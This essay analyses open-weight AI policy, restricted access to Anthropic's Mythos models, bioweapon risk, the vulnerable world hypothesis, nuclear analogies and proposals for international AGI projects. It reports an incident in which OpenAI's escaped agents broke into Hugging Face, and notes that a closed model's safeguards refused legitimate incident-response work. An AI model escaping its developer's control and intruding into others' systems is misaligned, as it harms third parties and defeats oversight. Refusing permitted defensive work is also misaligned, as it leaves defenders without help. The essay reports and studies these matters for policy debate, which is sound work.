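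Alexander has also changed his position, and is now neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). In OpenAI's early days, he had assumed that advanced AI would be a clever algorithm, so anyone who obtained it could become a frontier developer. It turned out to need enormous compute, so people who download a model can use it but can't build its successor. He also estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers time to warn everyone else. Both make open weights less dangerous than he had feared, but the lag also makes them a weaker defence against a monopoly.

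### Open weights, defensive technology and resilience

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and American companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

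The signatories admitted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But they argued that defenders need AI as good as the attackers', that more people can find and repair faults in an open model, and that a few closed models are "single points of failure". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives some reason to doubt the argument about single points of failure, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The argument about finding faults is stronger. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that open models have been key to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

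Both sides have strong commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and many other signatories build products on free models. Companies that sell access to closed models gain if regulators restrict free competitors, which critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, call regulatory capture. OpenAI has been on both sides. It signed the letter, which appeared two days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

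Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never wanted a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would be pointless because few criminals are legitimate American businesses. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and control risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that this would work only if China took part. The signatories want safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The two sides disagree mostly about timing. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable for password theft but much less so for a pandemic.

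Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cares less about who has AI than about what people build with it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, preferably ones that work without a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and software with fewer flaws. He liked the idea of many competing AIs but doubted that the balance would last, because he had seen Ethereum's developers struggle to stop any one program from dominating their network.

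Buterin is open to some global controls. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need approval every week from three international bodies. Each approval would cover either every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't stop a rival while letting a friend continue.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against restricting access to AI. They contrast nonproliferation, or limiting who can get capable AI, with resilience, or making society better able to withstand misuse and recover from it. A model has no information about whether the persuasive email it writes will be used for marketing or fraud, so they argue that it makes more sense to fight fraud with email filters and secure browsers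 than to try to build a model nobody can misuse. They also argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce when knowledge is widespread and costs are falling, and that it leaves everyone dependent on a few suppliers.

They are optimistic because they expect AI to change society over decades, as institutions adopt new technology slowly. This is plausible for hospitals and courts, but a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Resilience also doesn't require everyone to have the strongest AI, and better email filters and air filters are worth having under any policy on open weights.

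### Who gains more from access

The central disagreement is whether wide access does more for attackers or defenders. Suppose that releasing a model multiplies the number of attempted attacks by a, and multiplies the share of attempts that succeed by b. If the damage from each success stays the same, total damage changes by a factor of:

a × b

If attacks triple but better defences cut their success rate to a quarter of what it was, damage falls by 25%. If attacks rise by 50% and defences don't improve, damage also rises by 50%. So a domain can be dangerous even if AI creates few new attackers, provided defenders gain little. But the formula describes average damage, and a policy that reduces the average could still make the worst case more likely.

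An incident in July 2026 showed how restrictions can hurt defenders. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to investigate with a leading American model. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 traces the agents had left. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," said Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive. Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

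Delangue's company has a commercial interest in open models, but the incident is good evidence that crude safeguards can block legitimate defenders. It is weaker evidence for giving a model to everyone, because a developer could vet security teams in advance and lift the safeguards for them, as Anthropic has begun to do. But few companies know beforehand that they will be attacked, and they can't wait for approval during an attack. The attackers were closed models, as *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out, so a ban on open weights would have removed the defender's tool without affecting the attackers.

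### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can give a model to selected users instead of releasing it to everyone or keeping it secret. The United Nations panel observed in July that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 under its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

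In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that without them almost anyone could cheaply attack flawed software. Anthropic wanted the most important defenders to have a head start before other companies caught up. Some outsiders found this reasonable, including the independent software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

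European governments and banks were less happy. Most European cybersecurity agencies had little contact with Anthropic, while Britain was already running its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access to Mythos, because European banks couldn't realistically test their defences against an attacker with such a model. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported that no EU government could use Mythos shortly before euro-area finance ministers were due to discuss it, and that a senior official complained of having only rumours to go on. It also reported that the White House was blocking Anthropic from widening access while America's National Security Agency used the model.

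Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned that Anthropic's restrictions could deepen Europe's dependence on American suppliers. In the same article, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms". Her colleague Sandro Gozi argued more broadly that Europe could not depend on foreign companies or governments to understand its weaknesses.

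In April, sources told Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) that European banks would soon get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but the banks were still waiting a month later. By then Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access themselves.

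On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Ten days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government restored access at the end of June. As of September, only American organisations could get a later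 version, Mythos 5.1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one.

The episode supports the complaint that restricted access gives a lot of power to whoever keeps the list. Anthropic controlled it in April, and by June the US government did too. But the Bundesbank and the members of parliament asked for a place on the list, not for Anthropic to publish the weights. A place on the list would have helped Europe's banks without helping criminals. A longer list with published criteria and a right of appeal would meet much of their complaint. Britain got an early look, probably because its AI Security Institute already had staff who could test such a model. That suggests a country's inspectors can sometimes get access that its banks and ministries can't.

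### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing also provides the best evidence on whether a head start makes software safer. By late May, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to search over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Most of the serious flaws it found there had not yet been reported to the people who could fix them.

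| Serious flaws in open-source software, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without a full check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By November the gap between findings and recorded fixes had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were labelled "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded just 15 more fixes.

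These numbers make the programme look worse than it was. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), they had received 4,866 reports besides the 217 fixed cases, so the share fixed is about 4% of reported flaws, rather than 0.6%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the record also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing the model. In about three weeks, companies fixing their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7.

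AI helps defenders most when they own the code and have staff to fix it. Volunteers who maintain software for everyone else may need money and helpers more than another tool that finds faults. Giving them the model would help if it also wrote good patches, but someone would still have to review them and get users to install them.

How much a head start helps depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix a share r of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after t months is:

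(1 − r)ᵗ

GLM-5.3 came out five months after Mythos Preview. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 59% are left after five months, but if they fix 50% each month, only 3% are left. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would match Mythos within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3 was probably not a full match, but its release shows that defenders shouldn't count on having much more than five months.

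There has been no obvious disaster so far. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. This is mildly reassuring, but most of Anthropic's findings remain private, and attackers don't always get caught. In the long run, wide access is probably better for cybersecurity, because a good patch can protect every user at almost no cost. The danger comes in the months before people install it. That supports giving defenders a model first and the public later, although no single company can keep to this schedule if a rival publishes something similar.

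### Why biology may be different

Human immunity can't be improved quickly. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with common materials, while even the fastest vaccine programme takes years to protect everyone. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* generally favours open source, but similarly expects attack to outpace defence in the long term because human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. In the formula for total damage, b would stay close to 1, so any increase in attempts would increase the damage.

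It is less clear whether models already help would-be attackers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A laboratory trial has since reduced that uncertainty somewhat.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of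 those differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a true doubling of the success rate. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who may need help with only one difficult step. Most importantly, it can't show what later models do, since the novices used AI that is now well over a year old and that open-weight models have long since surpassed.

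Alexander accepts that AI could eventually make bioterrorism far worse, but doesn't think safety advocates should spend their political influence on banning open weights now. He thinks AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that most bioterrorists so far have been incompetent. Among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median death toll is zero. So he expects a small attack to come first and frighten governments into a ban.

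As he admits, attacks are so rare that AI might get through the whole range before anyone tries. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If serious attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance that none occurs in t years is:

P(no warning) = e^(−t/2)

With a doubling every four months, nine doublings take three years, and the chance of no warning is 22%. With a doubling every month, nine doublings take nine months, and the chance of no warning rises to 69%. Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, which would make a warning more likely.

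A larger problem is that a ban would prevent future releases but couldn't delete copies that people already have, so the warning has to come while the models already public are still fairly harmless. For biology, this makes a strong case for testing models before release. The cleaner air and disease monitoring that Buterin proposes would also help, because they reduce b whether or not governments control the models, but installing them in most of the world's buildings would take years.

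### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the strongest general objection to spreading powerful technology. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to wise policy.

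Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. If a bomb required only some metal, glass and an electric current instead of rare uranium or plutonium, almost anyone could destroy a city, and a few people would. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that most people strongly disapprove of, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

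This challenges Altman's idea that the good majority will contain the bad minority. If a billion people had such a weapon and one in ten million wanted to use it, there would be 100 attackers. If defenders stopped each one with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one would get through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The other 999,999,900 people could all be saints and it would make no difference, unless their good intentions somehow improved the 99%.

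Bostrom's remedies are drastic. States could become extremely good at preventive policing, and strong global governance could make them cooperate. To show what full prevention might involve, he described a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, while AI and human officers watch for forbidden activity. He did not recommend building this now, and he recognised that it could entrench a tyranny.

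People who favour wide access mainly reply by pointing to that danger. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance strict enough to control AI models would concentrate power in whoever had full access to the models. The watchers in Bostrom's example would have nearly everything an AI-enabled coup requires, including constant surveillance of their opponents. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, fears a milder result that he calls digital feudalism, in which people can't inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

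The reply doesn't show that Bostrom is wrong, because a black ball could exist even if every way of guarding against it were terrible. But the reply does give a good reason to police as little as possible. For biology, governments could check orders at the companies that make synthetic DNA, and test the few models capable enough to be dangerous, without watching everyone. The case for watching everyone is serious only if a single person could cause mass death with common materials and no such checkpoint. Nobody knows whether AI will produce a technology like that, and it is better to test a model for this before publishing it, since publication can't be reversed.

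### Would more nuclear powers make the world safer?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz suggested that a gradual increase in the number of nuclear states might make the world more peaceful. Leaders may be tempted into conventional war if they think they can win with few losses. Nuclear weapons make the possible destruction obvious, and even a weak state can deter a strong one if a few of its bombs would survive an attack. Waltz expected new nuclear states to become cautious for the same reason the old ones had.

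Scott Sagan answered him in a 1995 book they wrote together. Sagan pointed out that large organisations with their own habits and interests control nuclear weapons. Officers may favour preventive war, fail to protect their weapons from a first strike, or cause accidents. In earlier research, Sagan had found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for a saboteur. A faulty alarm at another base then sent pilots running to nuclear-armed aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

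History hasn't settled whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. No two nuclear states have fought an all-out war, but India and Pakistan fought a limited one in 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons. Sagan took the war as a sign of danger, while Waltz took the fact that it stayed limited as a sign that deterrence worked.

Altman's argument for many AIs resembles Waltz's, since both expect many holders to restrain each other. But Waltz was writing about nuclear-armed states, which have territory to lose and can usually be identified after an attack. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and acquiring them takes rare materials and usually years of work. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model within hours of its release, and an anonymous user may not fear retaliation. Someone who accepts Waltz's argument could therefore still oppose publishing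 a dangerous model.

A state with enough nuclear weapons to destroy its enemy's cities can deter an enemy with ten times as many. There may be no level of AI capability that is enough to deter a rival who is further ahead. If the leader's systems could disable everyone else's, a model six months behind might deter nobody. On the other hand, AI can find and fix the flaws that hackers exploit, whereas a nuclear weapon can't repair the damage done by other nuclear weapons.

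Sagan's worries apply more easily to AI, because companies have accidents just as armies do. OpenAI, for example, didn't intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which stays where its owner puts it, an AI agent may act in ways that none of its makers chose, and deterring its owner would do little to prevent that.

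## Proposals to hold capability in one place and share control of it

Someone who fears both one developer getting far ahead of the rest and many developers being careless might want the most capable AI built at only a few sites, with many parties having a say over what happens there. The Millennium Project (2024) asked how well it would work to put the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres, under a treaty that gave all member countries an equal right to use them. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposed treaty, would allow only an international joint laboratory to develop and run very high-risk AI.

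Keeping AI capability in one place under shared control would leave inspectors with few sites to monitor. But one party has to house the computers and hold the model's weights, and the other parties' votes matter only if that party continues to abide by them.

### One Western project

A single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could result from merging the developers, most of them American, or from closing all but the leader. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined how such a project would affect theft, racing and the concentration of power.

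A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, though regulation might do much the same. A merger would also end some useful competition, since rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to stop and test. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger cuts the American time to 20 months, the lead grows from 6 months to 10. But if China responds with a merger that cuts its own time to 25 months, the lead shrinks to 5, and both countries reach AGI sooner. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might blockade Taiwan to slow the project, and that a government that had set up the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

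They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western rivals to keep it in check, and it would work more closely with the White House because a president can give one project more attention than six. The government could make the project share its models with companies that adapt and sell them, but officials can repeal such a rule, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whatever the rules are.

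Security is the best reason for involving the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could give that help to several projects.

They tentatively conclude against merging, but that conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and admit that someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably prefer a single project.

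In a reply to Forethought's post, one reader compared each AGI project to a draw from Bostrom's urn. The reader thought the world should make as few draws as possible, because people are easier to kill than to protect, and so a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good. Davidson answered that one good project might save the others by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it, or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous.

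The disagreement is easy to put in numbers. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of building AGI safely, independently of the others:

| Number of projects | At least one is safe | All are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Five projects are much better than one if a single safe project can protect everybody, but nearly hopeless if a single unsafe project can destroy everybody. Davidson thinks the first case is closer to the truth for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. A reader doubted that a company would give its competitors a valuable secret, which seems a fair worry. Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

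Another reader, John Wentworth, thought a merger would slow AI down enormously. Hadshar and Davidson had treated bureaucracy as a threat to the American lead, but people who want more time for safety research might welcome the delay. One of the two replied that bureaucracy also makes a project less competent, and that the merged project would need to be very competent.

### Three international designs

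Bringing in several governments might reduce the danger that one president or chief executive ends up in control. The philosopher Will MacAskill developed such a plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Bengio (2025), proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that countries with strong but smaller AI industries jointly train models that each member could then adapt.

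| | MacAskill's project | Bengio's network | Shared base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Founding states, each with part of an encrypted copy | Not specified, but presumably the laboratories | Founders would decide |
| Who votes | Member states, according to their shares | Not specified, but an umbrella body sets the rules | Not specified, but member states oversee appointed managers |
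| What restrains a host state | Split weights, kill switches and data centres in several countries | Laboratories with similar AI in other countries | A few core sites, with other computers spread among members |
| What non-members receive | Access to models, some profits and promises about their sovereignty, on conditions | Safety methods and some beneficial uses | Possibly research partnerships |

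MacAskill's plan is the only one of the three with a voting rule, so it is also the easiest to criticise.

### MacAskill's plan

One proposed international project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

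The United States would get 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought defends this as a way to win American support and avoid bureaucratic delay. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

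That may protect the allies less than it seems to. If unsold shares don't count, then before anyone had bought any of the 23%, the American share of the vote would be:

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5%

This is just over two-thirds. In the main text, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so any four of the nine could block it. But his draft treaty leaves that rule out, and without it the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone.

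The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. This method hides a number, which here would be the key to the weights, and relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. For example, the number 7 can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x by giving three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Nine founders with a two-thirds rule would use a curve with powers of x up to x⁵, which takes six points to determine.

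A country outside the project would be in good standing if it attacked no member and did not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. It could then buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get a share of 10% of the profits, with half divided equally among countries and half according to population. If all 193 UN members qualified, a profit of $100 billion would bring each about $26 million from the equal half. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get about $900 million more from the other half. Members would cut off AI trade with countries not in good standing.

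Poor countries might well accept this, but it gives them money and access without control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends the exclusion even though it warns that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are good reasons to prefer a coalition of democracies to a dictator, but much weaker reasons for billions of people to accept a world government in which they have no vote.

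Intelsat's history is more encouraging. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. But important decisions needed another 12.5%, which meant some European support, and in practice members made most decisions unanimously. The founders had agreed to renegotiate, and the 1973 agreement capped the American share at 40%.

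A dominant country has given up control on schedule before. But a country with superintelligence would have much less reason to do so than a country with satellites, which needed ground stations on other countries' land. MacAskill's treaty would postpone the permanent arrangements for up to five years after AGI, though no later than 2045, and by then the host country might not need anyone's consent.

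MacAskill has grown more hesitant about such proposals. He now thinks it is more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio's main concern in 2023 was rogue AI, meaning AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human wanted it to. He wanted democracies to develop defensive AI that could outmatch it. A network of independent non-profit laboratories in several countries would build the defensive AI, mostly with government money, under rules that forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. In comments for an American advisory committee, Bengio said the laboratories would be like academic ones, except that their research would be classified and shared only within the network.

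If one democracy collapsed, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would still have AI of similar ability. This protection doesn't depend on the host obeying a vote, which is an advantage over MacAskill's plan. But a government that seized its local laboratory would get everything the network had shared. Thieves would also have ten laboratories to target, each worth robbing for the research they all share.

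The laboratories' independence would also be hard to keep, because governments would provide most of the funding and Bengio expected the laboratories to work closely with national security agencies. He wanted the umbrella body to have links with the United Nations, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries. The laboratories would probably share safety methods with all countries, and discoveries in areas such as medicine with outside researchers and companies. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) still lists the concentration of power as one of three catastrophic risks, along with destruction by weak actors and loss of control.

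### Sharing only the base model

Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of data and then adapt it to follow instructions or do particular jobs. The first stage costs the same however many people use the result, so it makes sense for countries to share that cost. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single Western project could be limited to training base models and testing their safety, while many private companies adapt the models and sell access.

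Abecassis and colleagues instead want to free countries such as France, Canada and South Korea from dependence on American and Chinese AI. In October 2025, known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the American total. These countries could still afford a joint project, since Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. At their growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the cost would reach about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill, however, expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which these countries probably could not afford. The project would also need American chips, so the US government could cut off its supply.

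The blueprint lets the founders choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights, and this choice largely determines who has control. If every member receives a copy, none can cut off the others, but any member can remove the safeguards. If members adapt the model on central computers, the weights are easier to guard, but the operator can shut a member out or secretly adapt the model for its own use. A project restricted to training base models is therefore safer than an ordinary monopoly only if outsiders can check that it does nothing else.

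The blueprint's version of the project would also add a frontier developer to those in the United States and China. That might reduce the two countries' power over everyone else, but it would spread capability as well as control.

### What governments did with the bomb

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its government offered to give them up. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspections alone could not keep national nuclear programmes peaceful. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. The plants would be spread across many countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would face others with similar plants. The laboratories Bengio proposes would restrain each other in much the same way.

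In June 1946, Bernard Baruch took a revised plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. He had added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to abandon its own project and admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb and knew how to make more. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

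MacAskill's plan would similarly require China to stop frontier training while an American-led project continued towards superintelligence. China could buy shares, but it would not be a founder, and the United States could outvote it on most matters. China would have to put a lot of trust in the promises about its sovereignty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required much less of the countries that already had weapons. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

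The IAEA tries to account for all nuclear material in peaceful use in countries without nuclear weapons. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. In the five weapon states, it can inspect only civilian facilities that the government has volunteered and can later withdraw, and it visits only some of those. Inspectors have no right to examine warheads, the factories that make them or military stocks of plutonium. A Kenyan can become an IAEA inspector and Kenya can sit on the agency's board, but neither role gives access to an American weapons laboratory.

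Enforcement is just as uneven, because the board can report a violation to the Security Council, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

Even so, the treaty's record is respectable. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine today, though alliances and the difficulty of making a bomb explain part of this. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA gained stronger powers afterwards. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

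Outsiders have sometimes examined weapons programmes when the owner had a reason to let them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and later let the IAEA check that they were gone. From 2011 to 2020, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the New START treaty, because each side wanted to count the other's weapons.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes AI versions of the IAEA and the NPT, along with an American-led allied project that would start small, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. A close copy of the nuclear system would help limit the number of frontier developers. It would do little to prevent an AI-enabled coup or a loss of control in countries that already have such developers, because inspectors would check that Brazil had no secret frontier model but have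 no right to examine an unreleased one in California. If governments also set a cut-off date like the NPT's 1967 one and announced it in advance, developers would have a reason to rush to qualify before it.

Models are also harder to account for than plutonium, because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left to count, while a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

### When the host has the machines

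Even if nine governments each have a vote, the country that hosts the project's computers could use its police and army to control them. In MacAskill's proposal, American data centres would hold half of the project's computing power. The United States could lock the other eight founders out of those centres with an order like the one that kept foreigners off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

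A partner in a shared facility has gone without its share of the output before. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion and acquired an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant on French soil. After the 1979 Iranian revolution, the two countries disputed the contract. Iran kept its stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

MacAskill's safeguards are meant to make a seizure pointless as well as illegal. If the United States took over its data centres while the weights were locked, it would have only one of the nine parts of the key. The other eight founders could still unlock their own copy and run it on the computers outside the country. But a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and a useful model would be running most of the time. A host with physical access to a working machine might be able to copy the decrypted weights, so splitting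 the key protects a stored model much better than a running one.

The leaders of all the founding states would also have kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept this, so he suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. A switch in every capital has dangers too. If each of nine leaders had a 1% chance per year of using theirs by mistake or as blackmail, the chance that at least one did so would be:

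1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 9%

Requiring several leaders to agree would make accidents rarer but give a host more time to disconnect the switches.

In the 1960s the United States began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe, partly so that an ally who seized one could not readily use it. The locks only had to hold until American forces could get the weapon back. If the United States seized a jointly controlled model held in Virginia, partners such as New Zealand and the Netherlands could not send troops to recover it, so any locks on the model would have to hold indefinitely.

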